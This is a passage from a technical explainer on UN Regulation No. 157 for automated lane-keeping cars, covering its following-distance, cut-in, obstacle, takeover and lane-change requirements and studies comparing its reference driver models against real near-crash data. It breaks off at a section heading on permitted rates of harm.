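From 10 km/h upward, the minimum time gap to the vehicle ahead is one second plus a tenth of a second for every 10 km/h of speed. For speeds between those listed in the table, the manufacturer interpolates, so a car at 45 km/h needs a gap of 1.45 s, or 18.1 m. Below 7.2 km/h, the minimum distance stays at 2 m. Buses and trucks need longer gaps, up to 2.4 s (40 m) at 60 km/h.

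A time gap that grows with speed makes physical sense. If the following car has weaker brakes than the car ahead, the difference between their braking distances grows with the square of the speed, while the distance provided by a constant time gap grows only in proportion to speed. The drafters, however, had a more practical source in traffic rules. In a February 2021 session report reproduced in *UN R157*, a page on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, South Korea's expert noted that these rules governed the time gaps.

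The two cars in the RSS example needed 17 m and 44 m at 60 km/h. The table requires 26.7 m of both, which is more than the first needs and far less than the second needs. A second requirement corrects for this by making the system avoid hitting the vehicle ahead even if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can. Suppose the lead car brakes at 10 m/s², the highest value designers should expect under German rules, and the automated car manages 6 m/s². At 26.7 m, the automated car must then be braking within 1.05 s. If it needs longer, it must stay farther back than the table requires.

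The regulation combines a fixed minimum distance with a performance requirement, and each makes up for a weakness of the other. An inspector can check the minimum by measuring only distance and speed. The performance requirement requires poorly equipped cars to keep a longer distance, without anyone having to agree on RSS parameters in advance.

The performance requirement doesn't apply if the vehicle ahead has just moved in from another lane and left less than the minimum distance. The automated car must then restore the gap at the next opportunity, without harsh braking unless there is an emergency. Without this exception, every tight merge would make the car brake hard in front of the traffic behind.

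### Which cut-ins a car must survive

Engineers call it a *cut-in* when another vehicle moves from an adjacent lane into the space ahead. A rule on following distance is no help here, because the other driver chooses the gap. At some point the gap is so small that no car could avoid a crash, and the regulation has to say where that point lies. It requires the system to avoid a collision whenever

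TTC > v ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the closing speed in m/s.

The regulation gives no derivation, but the formula follows from basic mechanics. A car that closes on another at *v* and brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of v² ÷ (2 × 6) to match the other's speed. Dividing this gap by *v* gives the first term, a TTC. The second term adds 0.35 s for the delay before the brakes take effect, while the gap keeps shrinking at the full closing speed.

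Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car at 30 km/h moves in ahead of it. The closing speed is 8.33 m/s, so the limit is 8.33 ÷ 12 + 0.35 = 1.04 s, or a gap of 8.7 m. The automated car closes 2.9 m of this gap during the 0.35 s delay and 5.8 m while braking. If the gap were exactly at the limit, the automated car would slow to 30 km/h just as the bumpers touched.

| Closing speed | Limit (TTC) | Gap at the limit |
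|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.58 s | 1.6 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.04 s | 8.7 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.51 s | 20.9 m |
| 80 km/h | 2.20 s | 48.9 m |

The TTC limit rises with closing speed, an adjustment the Swedish conflict researchers had also found necessary. The limit depends only on the difference between the two vehicles' speeds. A car at 130 km/h must also avoid a collision when another vehicle moves in 8.7 m ahead at 100 km/h, even though the car covers that distance in a quarter of a second.

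The formula uses the time to collision (TTC) measured when the outer edge of the other vehicle's front tire is 0.3 m past the lane marking. Drivers often wander toward a line or touch it without changing lanes, and a system that braked each time would be a nuisance and a danger to the cars behind. However, waiting until the tire is that far over the line uses up some of the time available to respond.

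The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 s before its tire reaches that point. With the 0.35 s delay, this gives the system at least 1.07 s from the first visible movement to effective braking. The requirement also excludes the most abrupt cut-ins. In a 3.5 m wide lane, the tires of a centered 1.9 m wide car are about 0.8 m from the marking, so the car must move 1.1 m sideways to reach the measuring point. If it does so in less than 0.72 s, at an average of more than 1.5 m/s, the formula doesn't apply.

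The rule also does not apply if the other driver cuts in and then brakes, because it assumes that the car cutting in keeps its speed. This is a large exclusion, since drivers often cut in because traffic ahead is slowing. The careful-driver standard, which sets no numeric limit, covers those cases.

Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024) tested how demanding the formula is in *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*. They simulated cut-ins with initial gaps of up to 60 m and sideways speeds of 0.1 to 3 m/s, and compared several models of how the car behind might react to the same cases. At speeds of up to 60 km/h, a car that reacted as the regulation's formula implies crashed in 14.9 percent of cases, and a car that followed RSS crashed in 5.3 percent. At 70 to 130 km/h, the figures were 20.8 and 10.4 percent. These figures are useful for comparing the two models, but they don't estimate crash rates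 on real motorways, because many of the simulated cases were ones in which no driver could have avoided a crash.

Alms and colleagues conclude that even a simple real system could do better than the regulation requires in some situations, and they could not tell whether the drafters had intended this. The general duty partly answers the criticism. A manufacturer whose car could safely have avoided a crash at a TTC of 0.9 s can't defend itself by pointing out that the formula required avoidance only above 1.04 s. But a number that a track test can check is likely to matter more at approval than a duty that becomes specific only after a crash.

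### Obstacles and pedestrians

The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or any other obstruction in its lane from any speed at which it is allowed to operate. By comparison, the European truck rule of 2012 allowed a truck to hit a stationary car at 60 km/h. The car must detect an obstruction early enough to stop, so the regulation also sets a minimum range for the forward sensors, calculated for braking at 5 m/s². The last two columns below show how much of that range the car needs for braking and how long it can travel before it must start braking.

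| Maximum speed | Minimum sensor range | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Time left before braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 1.1 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49 m | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 0.5 s |

The original regulation set the 46 m range, and the amendment added the longer ones. At these minimum ranges, the faster cars have about half as much time to recognize an obstacle and respond, unless they brake harder than 5 m/s². A manufacturer can install sensors that exceed the minimum.

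The regulation accounts for slippery roads, where a car can't brake at 5 m/s², by requiring the system to lower its maximum speed to suit the available grip and visibility. It doesn't specify by how much, but the manufacturer must demonstrate its strategy and the technical service must approve it.

The system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h, a normal walking pace, if the car would otherwise hit them within 0.2 m of its center line. This requirement does not cover someone who runs or who steps out from behind a stopped truck. Pedestrians are not supposed to be on these roads, but people do get out of their cars after a breakdown or a crash.

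In the original version, the car had to pass this test at speeds up to its maximum operating speed, which could not exceed 60 km/h. The amendment more than doubled the permitted speed but left the pedestrian requirement at 60 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the system only has to "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision", and the regulation sets no pass mark for those strategies.

### The line at 5 m/s²

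The same braking rate, 5 m/s², separates ordinary driving from an emergency. A collision risk is "imminent" if the car can't avoid the collision by braking at less than that rate. The system must then carry out an emergency maneuver, with full braking if necessary. Any braking demand above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency maneuver.

The TTC at this line depends on the closing speed. If the other vehicle holds its speed and the brakes respond at once, the TTC is 0.5 s at a closing speed of 5 m/s and 2.5 s at 25 m/s.

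Once the line is crossed, the system may wait until the danger has passed before switching off at the driver's request. It may also weaken or ignore the driver's steering and pedal inputs if they created the danger. An onboard recorder must log when the emergency maneuver starts and ends, so investigators can check how often a car got into such situations.

The values are fairly consistent with each other. A car that detects a stationary obstacle at the minimum range can stop without an emergency maneuver if it reacts quickly enough. The cut-in formula assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s², so a cut-in at the limit always leads to an emergency maneuver.

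### Ten seconds to take over

When the system reaches a motorway exit, a section without lane markings or anything else it can't handle, it issues a *transition demand*, asking the driver to take over. It must intensify the request within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a *minimum risk maneuver*, which brings it to a stop with its hazard lights on. Except after a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning this maneuver. During the maneuver, it should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s².

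For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. Ten seconds of driving followed by a stop at 4 m/s² takes about 200 m at 60 km/h and about 520 m at 130 km/h, so at the higher speed the request must come at least half a kilometer before the exit.

The ten seconds a driver has to respond to a takeover request are much longer than the warning the sensors give. A car with the minimum sensor range detects an obstacle 2.8 s before reaching it at 60 km/h, and 4.2 s before at 130 km/h. The driver can't be the safety backup for anything that appears suddenly. The regulation therefore requires the system to keep driving during the request and to do any emergency braking itself. Many other rules on automation rely on a person to intervene without comparing the time the person needs with the time available.

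The system must also check that the driver is present and attentive. It must ask the driver to take over (a transition demand) if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. If it detects fewer than two signs of attention, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it must issue a transition demand. A manufacturer that used the full time allowed at each stage could let a car carry a sleeping driver for 55 seconds, or about 2 km at 130 km/h, before it started to stop.

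This is less alarming than it sounds, because the system is still driving and must avoid collisions. But the 30-, 15- and 10-second intervals are compromises between safety and annoyance, not values determined by physics like a braking distance. The regulation also requires manufacturers to justify their attention signals and time intervals with evidence, and lets them claim at most 30 seconds.

### Who proposed the cut-in values

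Most of the numbers in the original regulation took their final form within a few weeks. The working papers listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* include a draft dated 10 January 2020 and a near-final one dated 5 March. An informal group on automated steering did the early work, and its members submitted papers almost daily in late January.

France and Germany drafted the technical requirements and tests. On 21 January, two industry associations, OICA for carmakers and CLEPA for European suppliers, responded to proposed limits on deceleration. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre supplied a speed profile for testing how cars follow one another. On 23 January, the Centre and the Commission commented on the test protocols, and Japan proposed performance thresholds for the cut-in test. OICA and CLEPA proposed their own performance requirements the next day.

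The draft then went to GRVA, WP.29's working party on automated vehicles. At its February session, Germany presented the reasons for the cut-in requirements, and OICA submitted a paper on when a car should have to avoid a collision. The terms of the formula were still open, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, which cites OICA's paper in connection with them. The report doesn't list the competing values or identify who proposed the 6 m/s² or the 0.35 s. Germany and Japan clearly pushed for a numeric cut-in rule, and the carmakers had input on its terms.

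At that session, Japan also presented an appendix of critical traffic scenarios, which later grew into the annex with the simulated drivers. GlobalAutoRegs (2020) records that the Commission wanted the appendix's parameters to agree with those of the cut-in formula, and that Russia asked how the two related. Both points mattered because a manufacturer needs to know which one applies if the formula and a simulated driver give different results on whether a car could have avoided a particular cut-in.

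In March, GRVA adopted a text without square brackets, which UN drafters use to mark unsettled wording, and sent it to WP.29 for the June vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But by September, the industry associations were asking for clarity on the definition of imminent collision, the following distance and the time to collision (TTC) in the cut-in rule, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. France asked whether the system had to detect approaching emergency vehicles. GRVA agreed that in principle it did, since traffic rules require drivers to make way for them, but noted that it still had to define "approaching".

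### From 60 to 130 km/h

In July 2020, three weeks after the vote on the original regulation, Germany proposed raising the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. A system limited to 60 km/h is useful only in traffic jams, while one that can reach 130 km/h covers nearly all motorway driving. In September, the European Commission, China, South Korea, the UK and seven other European countries were broadly in favor. Switzerland objected that it was already revising its traffic law on the basis of the 60 km/h limit. Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposal and pointed to WP.29's agreed work program for automated vehicles.

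WP.29 referred the question to a group of interested experts, which worked on it through 2021. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) reports that the forum adopted the amendment in June 2022. It took effect on 4 January 2023. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk maneuver, so that a car whose driver doesn't respond can try to reach the hard shoulder instead of stopping in a fast lane.

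The table of time gaps still ends at 60 km/h. Above that speed, the system must follow the minimum distances in the traffic rules of the country where it is driving. If the table's pattern continued, a car at 130 km/h would need a gap of 2.3 s, or 83 m, compared with 72 m under the two-second rule that many driving schools teach. The regulation therefore sets no following distance of its own at the speeds where a crash does the most harm, even though dozens of countries recognize approvals under it.

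National rules are not the only limit on following distance, because the duty to avoid a vehicle that brakes at full force applies at every speed. Suppose an automated car travelling at 130 km/h responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², while the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s². The automated car needs a gap of about 62 m, or 1.7 s, even if local law permits less. If it could brake at 8 m/s², it would need only about 34 m. The implicit minimum therefore varies from car to car, as it does under RSS.

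Reliance on national law also creates practical problems, because a car that crosses a border must switch to another country's rules at once. In 2026, GRVA approved a draft supplement, submitted by OICA and amended with British help, to clarify the requirements for systems that drivers can activate in several territories. WP.29 is due to vote on it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### How much a lane change may inconvenience others

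The amendment also brought in limits on lane changes. When an automated car moves over, a faster vehicle coming up from behind may have to slow down. The regulation puts a figure on how much of this is acceptable. For an ordinary lane change, three numbers apply unless national traffic rules are more specific:

- The approaching vehicle must not have to brake harder than 3.0 m/s².
- The calculation allows its driver 0.4 s to react after the automated car starts to cross the line, or 1.4 s in some cases.
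- The distance between the vehicles must never fall below what the automated car travels in 1.0 s.

The reaction time is 0.4 s instead of 1.4 s if the automated car has already been moving sideways within its lane for at least a second, with the approaching vehicle fully in its sensors' view. The time is one second shorter because the approaching driver has already had a second's notice.

When an automated car at 100 km/h pulls out ahead of a car approaching at 130 km/h, the closing speed is 8.3 m/s. The approaching car gains 3.3 m during the reaction time and 11.6 m while it brakes, and a gap of 27.8 m must remain at the end. The automated car therefore needs a gap of about 43 m before it crosses the line, or 51 m with the longer reaction time.

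If the sensors detect no vehicle behind, the system must assume that one is just beyond their range, travelling at 30 km/h over the speed limit or 160 km/h, whichever is lower. In the worst case, an automated car at 100 km/h needs a rear sensor range of about 81 m. This is a sensible way to handle what a sensor can't see, but it fails where drivers go much faster than 160 km/h, as they legally may on parts of the German autobahn. A car approaching at 200 km/h would need about 168 m to slow down as gently as the rule is meant to ensure.

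The limits are looser when the car changes lanes during a minimum risk maneuver. The car may then force an approaching vehicle to brake at up to 3.7 m/s², and may leave a gap of only half a second if it is moving toward a slower lane or the hard shoulder. When the car swerves into another lane to avoid a crash, the regulation requires only that other drivers not have to brake "unmanageably".

Germany proposed a correction in November 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs. WP.29 adopted it in June 2025 as part of Supplement 4 to the amended regulation, and all 37 parties present voted in favor. The supplement limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can "assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle". Heavy buses and trucks may change lanes only where the target lane has a speed limit for every category of vehicle. The regulators chose to restrict where the system may change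 lanes rather than raise the assumed 160 km/h, which would have required longer-range sensors on every car that changes lanes.

### The cars that gained approval

Manufacturers were slow to use the regulation. The German government reported, in a Bundestag document from the parliamentary term that ended in 2021, that no one had yet applied for approval of a car with this degree of automation. Honda obtained approval for a traffic-jam system in November 2020 under Japan's national rules, and leased out about 100 cars with it. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority granted the first approval under Regulation No. 157 in December 2021, for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot at up to 60 km/h. BMW began offering a similar system with the same top speed in its 7 Series in 2024.

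At the end of 2024, the German authority approved a version of Drive Pilot for speeds up to 95 km/h. At that speed, the regulation requires the forward sensors to have a range of at least 82.5 m. Two years after the amendment took effect, the top speed of the fastest of these systems was still 35 km/h below the legal maximum.

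## The simulated careful driver, and how it compared with real ones

Regulation No. 157 forbids automated cars from causing reasonably preventable crashes, but whether a crash is preventable depends on who is driving. If another car cuts in close ahead, a racing driver might brake in time when a tired commuter would not, and a computer could brake before either of them noticed the car. An authority can't apply the rule until someone specifies which driver to use as the standard.

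The regulation specifies a competent and careful human driver, but such drivers differ from one another, and nobody can put them through thousands of near-crashes to see which crashes they avoid. Annex 3 therefore describes two simulated drivers, called *reference driver models*. Each is a set of rules for when and how hard a driver brakes. An engineer runs the model through a simulated scenario, such as a cut-in at a certain speed and distance. If the model avoids the crash, the scenario counts as preventable and the automated car should avoid it too. If the model crashes, the automated car is excused for crashing. Under the United Nations text, the models are guidance, and automated cars are expected to avoid some crashes that these simulated drivers can't.

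Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, explain why regulators took this approach. The team works at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which helped draft Regulation No. 157. Regulators could instead set a target for crashes or injuries, but manufacturers would find it very hard to prove before sale that their cars will meet it. Regulators could also dictate how the car must drive, but that could lock in poor driving. Regulation No. 157 mostly defines situations that the car must handle safely. Authorities can check these fairly easily, but they reveal little about how many crashes the cars will have on the road. Arbitrary limits could also do harm, and a driver model is supposed to make the limits less arbitrary.

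### Model 1: fixed delays, then full braking

The first model, which came from Japanese experts, handles a cut-in in five steps:

1. The driver ignores the other car until its center is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. Up to that point, the model treats sideways movement as normal wandering.
2. The driver then takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk.
3. Another 0.75 s pass before the driver starts to brake.
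4. The driver brakes only if the time to collision (TTC) is no more than 2 s.
5. Braking builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²), or to 0.85 g once the other car is fully in front.

The simulated driver responds slowly but brakes hard. The cut-in formula in the main text assumes an automated car that responds in only 0.35 s but brakes less hard, at 6 m/s².

The driver also never slows down as a precaution. If a car at 30 km/h moves in 25 m ahead, the TTC is 3 s, and the driver continues at 60 km/h until the gap has shrunk to 16.7 m, then brakes as hard as the model allows.

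The model covers two more scenarios, and in both the driver starts 2 s behind the vehicle ahead. In a *cut-out*, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stationary one, and the 0.4 s begin when the departing vehicle's center leaves the wandering zone. In the other scenario, the vehicle ahead brakes, and the 0.4 s begin when its deceleration exceeds 5 m/s². According to the annex, the 2 s gap lets the driver avoid a vehicle that brakes at up to 1 g.

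At 60 km/h, an automated car may follow 1.6 s behind the vehicle ahead, which is 6.7 m closer than the modeled driver it has to match. If that driver followed as closely and the vehicle ahead braked at a full 1 g from the start, the driver would need about 28 m to avoid a crash but have only 26.7 m. The automated car must still avoid this crash, because the main text separately requires it to cope with full braking by the vehicle ahead.

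### Where the annex and the main text disagree

The simulated driver and the cut-in formula can give different results. For example, when a car at 30 km/h cuts in ahead of an automated car at 60 km/h, the formula's limit is a gap of 8.7 m, measured when the front tire of the car cutting in is 0.3 m past the lane marking.

The regulation doesn't give the gap that model 1 needs at that point, so the figures below are an original calculation from the annex's parameters. They assume a 3.5 m lane and a 1.8 m wide car that starts in the middle of its lane and moves sideways at a constant speed.

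If the other car moves sideways at 1 m/s, it leaves the wandering zone after 0.375 s. The driver has perceived the risk at 0.775 s and starts to brake at 1.525 s. The other car's tire starts 0.85 m from the marking and reaches the measuring point after 1.15 s. From then on, the gap shrinks by 3.1 m before the driver starts to brake and by another 7.0 m during braking, so the driver needs a gap of 10.1 m at that point.

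At 0.5 m/s, the other car takes twice as long to move over, but the driver's delays stay the same. The driver therefore starts braking before the car reaches the measuring point and needs a gap of only 3.8 m there.

| Sideways speed | Model 1 starts to brake | Gap model 1 needs | Gap in the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 s before the measuring point | 3.8 m | 8.7 m |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.18 s after it | 8.5 m | 8.7 m |
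| 1.0 m/s | 0.38 s after it | 10.1 m | 8.7 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.63 s after it | 12.2 m | 8.7 m |

The two tests agree only at a sideways speed of about 0.8 m/s. For faster cut-ins, the main text requires more than the simulated driver can do, which is reasonable because an automated car should react faster than a person. The rule for slower cut-ins is harder to defend. If a car drifts over at 0.5 m/s and leaves a gap of 6 m, the simulated driver avoids the crash, but the formula doesn't require the automated car to avoid it. An authority would have to rely on the general duty to avoid preventable crashes, and use the annex to argue that this crash was preventable.

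Even the annex's model can be read in more than one way. In the UN text, the distance the other car moves during the perception step is its sideways speed multiplied by 0.4 s. Mattas and colleagues describe the same model with a fixed distance of 0.72 m, which is what a car covers in 0.4 s at 1.8 m/s, the highest sideways speed they simulated. A slower car takes longer to cover 0.72 m, so the simulated driver notices it later. With that version, the gap needed in the example is about 12 m at both 0.5 and 1 m/s, while the UN version gives 4 m for the slower cut-in.

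### Model 2: braking in proportion to the risk

The second model, the *fuzzy safety model*, comes from Mattas and colleagues and entered the regulation with the amendment that raised the speed limit to 130 km/h. Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true. A gap can be, say, 46 percent unsafe, and the simulated driver then brakes with 46 percent of the force it would use for a fully unsafe gap.

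The model first predicts whether the other car, at its current sideways speed, would reach the driver's path before the driver had completely passed it, with a margin of 0.1 s. If not, the driver does nothing. The model has no wandering zone for cut-ins, so any movement toward the driver can count.

The model then compares the gap with two distances:

d(safe) = vτ + v² ÷ (2 × 4) − u² ÷ (2 × 7) + 2

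d(unsafe) = vτ + v² ÷ (2 × 6) − u² ÷ (2 × 7)

Here *v* is the driver's speed, *u* is the other car's speed and τ (tau) is a reaction time of 0.75 s. These are the safe-distance formulas of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) without the acceleration term. They assume that the other car might brake at 7 m/s² and that the driver brakes either comfortably, at 4 m/s², or hard, at 6 m/s². The model subtracts a 2 m margin from the gap and converts the remaining distance to a score, from 0 at the safe distance to 1 at the unsafe distance. It then multiplies the comfortable braking rate by that score.

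A second, "critical" rating covers more urgent cases. It assumes that the other car holds its speed, and asks whether comfortable braking would still be enough to match it. If not, the driver brakes at between 4 and 6 m/s². For a driver at a steady 60 km/h and another car at 30 km/h, the formulas give these responses:

| Gap | Braking |
|---|---|
| More than 46 m | None |
| 46 to 33 m | Rises from 0 to 4 m/s² |
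| 33 to 15 m | 4 m/s² |
| 15 to 12 m | Rises from 4 to 6 m/s² |
| Less than 12 m | 6 m/s² |

The fuzzy driver starts each response 0.75 s after the need arises. In the cut-in at 1 m/s, this lets it avoid a crash with a gap of about 4.5 m at the measuring point, less than half of what model 1 needs, even though it brakes less hard. If the actual gap is 6 m, the crash is preventable under the fuzzy model but not under model 1, and the annex doesn't rank the two models.

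The drawback of responding this early is that the driver also reacts to small sideways movements. Suppose the other car is 40 m ahead and both cars are 4.5 m long. The driver would need almost six seconds to pass it, so a sideways drift of only 0.3 m/s is enough for the driver to predict a conflict. The driver would then brake at 1.8 m/s² for a car that may just be wandering within its lane.

### Ordinary driving on German motorways

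Mattas and colleagues compared four simulated drivers: model 1, the fuzzy model, one that followed RSS, and one that did only what the main text's cut-in formula implies. They first tested them in thousands of artificial cut-ins. Similar sets of crashes counted as unavoidable under model 1 and the formula, since both respond only to emergencies. The RSS and fuzzy drivers began to brake earlier, so they avoided many crashes in which the other car started far ahead and moved over slowly.

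RSS also caused some crashes. When the other car was close ahead, much slower and moving over gently, a driver who did nothing would have passed it before it entered the lane. The RSS driver braked as a precaution and was still alongside when the other car moved in. The fuzzy model's sideways check prevents this mistake.

The researchers then used highD, a set of drone recordings of traffic at six places on German motorways near Cologne. They selected cut-ins in which the TTC fell to 5 s or less. Nobody crashed in any of the recordings, so a model of a careful driver should classify all of these cut-ins as preventable. To check for false alarms, they also ran the models on pairs of cars that drove close together in neighboring lanes without changing lanes.

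Mattas and colleagues describe three cases in which the driver behind began to slow gently a few seconds before the other car reached the lane marking. People evidently anticipate cut-ins, which neither model 1 nor the formula can do. The researchers conclude that the regulation's original requirements were a step forward but in some cases overlooked what a driver can prevent by driving defensively, and that their model captures this ability.

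The recordings support the claim about anticipation better than they support any particular numbers. The team was testing its own model, and it did not fit the parameters to the data because it considered the sample small. The paper sets comfortable braking at 3 m/s², while the regulation uses 4 m/s². In the example above, this change alone moves the point where the driver starts to brake from 58 m to 46 m. Mattas and colleagues acknowledge that no fixed model can perfectly represent a careful driver, since people drive differently in different conditions.

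### Thirty-eight near-crashes

A model may behave sensibly in normal traffic and still fail in an emergency, which is when its output matters. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both of the annex's models on real near-crashes. They found no earlier study that had done so.

Their cases came from SHRP2, a US project that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers with cameras and radar. In each case, another car cut in abruptly, the driver braked, and the cars did not collide. The researchers reconstructed the other car's path from the video, largely by hand. They then removed the driver's braking, let the car continue at a constant speed, and put each model in control to see when it would brake and whether it would crash.

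| Result in 38 near-crashes | Model 1 | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later but did not crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake and did not crash | 4 | 0 |

Model 1 braked in 34 of the 38 cases. It braked later than the human driver in 27 of them, and its median delay relative to the human across all 34 was 0.5 s. It crashed in three cases in which the real drivers had avoided a crash. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a crash, so the simulated careful driver failed to prevent one in eight of those crashes.

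In all three crashes, the other car moved sideways relatively fast. This fits the calculation above, in which model 1 needs more room the faster the other car moves over. The model uses only the other car's position, so it takes the same 1.15 s to respond to a fast swerve as to a slow drift. The human drivers braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane in 63 percent of cases, compared with 35 percent for model 1.

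The fuzzy model erred in the other direction, braking a median of 0.7 s before the human and, in five cases, more than 2 s before. It once braked for a car still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues also note that in the German recordings, the fuzzy model often responded to cars that never crossed the lane marking.

If a regulator uses an overcautious driver as the standard, the regulation can count a crash as preventable when no careful person could have prevented it. Suppose a car drifts slightly toward its neighbor, stays in its lane for a second or two, and suddenly cuts in. The fuzzy driver slows down because of the drift and avoids the crash, while a careful human would ignore the drift and might crash. An automated car designed to match the model might also brake needlessly so often that it annoys its passengers and surprises the drivers behind it.

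Mattas and colleagues argued in 2022 that a model doesn't need to match the timing of human braking, as long as it correctly classifies crashes as preventable or unpreventable. By that standard, the fuzzy model was right in all 38 cases and model 1 was wrong in three. But none of these cases ended in a crash, so a model that classified every case as preventable would also have scored 38 out of 38. To find out whether a model sets too high a standard, researchers would need cases in which careful drivers crashed. Olleja and colleagues recommend including crashes in future tests for a similar reason.

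### Were the real drivers careful?

The comparison also depends on who the 38 drivers were, as the preprint of the same title discusses (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024). Two thirds of them were under 35, compared with 32 percent of licensed drivers in the United States, and younger drivers tend to notice hazards later. SHRP2 found most of its near-crashes by searching for sudden maneuvers such as harsh braking. It therefore missed drivers who saw the danger early and slowed gently, but also those who noticed nothing and avoided a crash by luck.

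The selection of cases could have introduced further bias. The search produced 685 events, but the researchers had the resources to closely review only the first 209 usable ones. They excluded events in which the driver was distracted, which biases the sample toward careful drivers, and events that looked harmless on video, which probably biases it toward risky ones. They also excluded drivers who steered around the other car, because neither model can steer.

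They can't determine the net effect, but they believe the sample resembles average or somewhat worse drivers more than careful ones. If so, the case against model 1 is stronger than it appears from the numbers, because a careful driver should have braked earlier than these people, and the model mostly braked later. The case against the fuzzy model becomes weaker, since a careful driver ought to brake earlier than a mediocre one. The better evidence against that model is that it brakes for cars that aren't cutting in.

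Another possible bias is that the study used only near-crashes, so the humans' perfect record was guaranteed and any substitute driver could only match it or do worse. This probably explains little of the difference, because only three of the 685 events were crashes, while model 1 crashed in three out of 38. The sample is too small to give a precise failure rate, but it does show that model 1 can excuse crashes that ordinary people avoid.

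Olleja and colleagues suggest that a better model would respond to urgency, for instance by accounting for the other car's sideways speed. They also recommend considering NIEON, a model that Engström and co-workers at the robotaxi company Waymo presented in 2024. The name stands for a non-impaired road user with eyes on the conflict. This simulated driver is sober and watching the right place at the right moment, which rules out many of the usual causes of human crashes.

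NIEON represents the driver's expectations about what others will do and updates them as events unfold. The driver responds when something clearly violates those expectations, rather than when another car crosses a fixed line. A sudden swerve should therefore cause an earlier response than a slow drift, a distinction that model 1 does not make. A regulator that adopted such a model would still have to decide how much surprise it takes to make a careful driver brake. That amount would be less familiar than a distance of 0.375 m and harder for an inspector to check.

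### How the choice of scenarios changes the verdict

Even a perfect driver model produces results only for the scenarios that engineers give it. In a real cut-in, both cars continually change speed and direction. The annex reduces a cut-in to a few numbers, such as the initial gap, the two speeds along the road and a constant sideways speed. This simplification, called *parameterization*, lets engineers generate many more scenarios than anyone has recorded and estimate how often each kind occurs.

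de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, tested how much this simplification matters. They took 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 cases of braking by the vehicle ahead from the highD recordings. They ran each one with ten initial time gaps, from 2 s down to 0.2 s, because the original distances would have produced no crashes. Then they repeated the runs with simplified versions of the same events and checked whether the verdicts changed.

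Simplified versions of recorded events often gave different results from the recordings. In cut-ins, the simplified version came closer to the recording when it included the other car's average acceleration, which the annex leaves out. Versions in which the other car changed lanes instantly mostly produced false failures, because they left the driver less time to react. For braking by the vehicle ahead, the annex's steady deceleration caused the more dangerous error of false passes, with drivers passing many simplified tests but failing the recorded originals.

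Which simulated driver did better also depended on the pass mark. The driver based on the main text's formula crashed in 349 of 3,620 cut-in runs, and model 1 crashed in 538. When the researchers instead counted every run in which the TTC fell below 1 s as a failure, the formula's driver failed 2,249 times and model 1 only 457 times. Model 1 could have fewer TTC failures than crashes because some crashes were side impacts, for which the researchers calculated no TTC.

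The set of scenarios can even change the order in which the models rank. Alms and colleagues, who used an artificial grid of cut-ins, ran the same four types of driver as de Gelder and Op den Camp. These are the percentages of cut-ins that ended in a crash:

| Simulated driver | Alms and colleagues, up to 60 km/h | Alms and colleagues, 70–130 km/h | de Gelder and Op den Camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main-text formula | 14.9 | 20.8 | 9.6 |
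| Model 1 | 25.5 | 26.9 | 14.9 |
| Fuzzy model | 5.6 | 11.5 | 10.7 |
| RSS | 5.3 | 10.4 | 7.3 |

On the artificial grid, the fuzzy driver crashed much less often than the formula-based driver, but in the cut-ins from real traffic it crashed slightly more often. The difference in scenarios may not explain the whole reversal, because the studies also differ in speeds and other settings. Model 1 came last in all three columns, which is consistent with its poor result in the American near-crashes.

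A manufacturer that could choose its own driver model, scenarios and pass mark could probably find a combination that its car passes. De Gelder and Op den Camp propose that Regulation No. 157 should require an explicit justification for how a test simplifies its scenarios, tailored to the system, the type of scenario and the measure. They don't recommend simply adding more detail, because each extra parameter makes it harder to estimate how common a scenario is and to cover the full range of cases. They suggest continuing to replay recorded events alongside the simplified scenarios, so that engineers notice when the two start to give different results.

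## Setting a permitted rate of harm

Every rule described so far depends on a list of situations, and someone has to decide which situations to include and how severe each may be. A regulator can avoid much of this work by setting an outcome target instead, such as a maximum number of deaths per hour of driving. Manufacturers could then choose any following distance or braking strategy that kept the death rate within the limit.

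An outcome target also covers harm that nobody foresaw. In 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. No numeric limit in Regulation No. 157 deals with a person trapped under the car, but a count of injuries would include the pedestrian's.

Human driving is the usual standard for automated cars. Engineers say the cars have a *positive risk balance* if they cause less harm overall than people would in the same conditions, even if they cause some crashes that a person would have avoided.

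### One death in ten million hours

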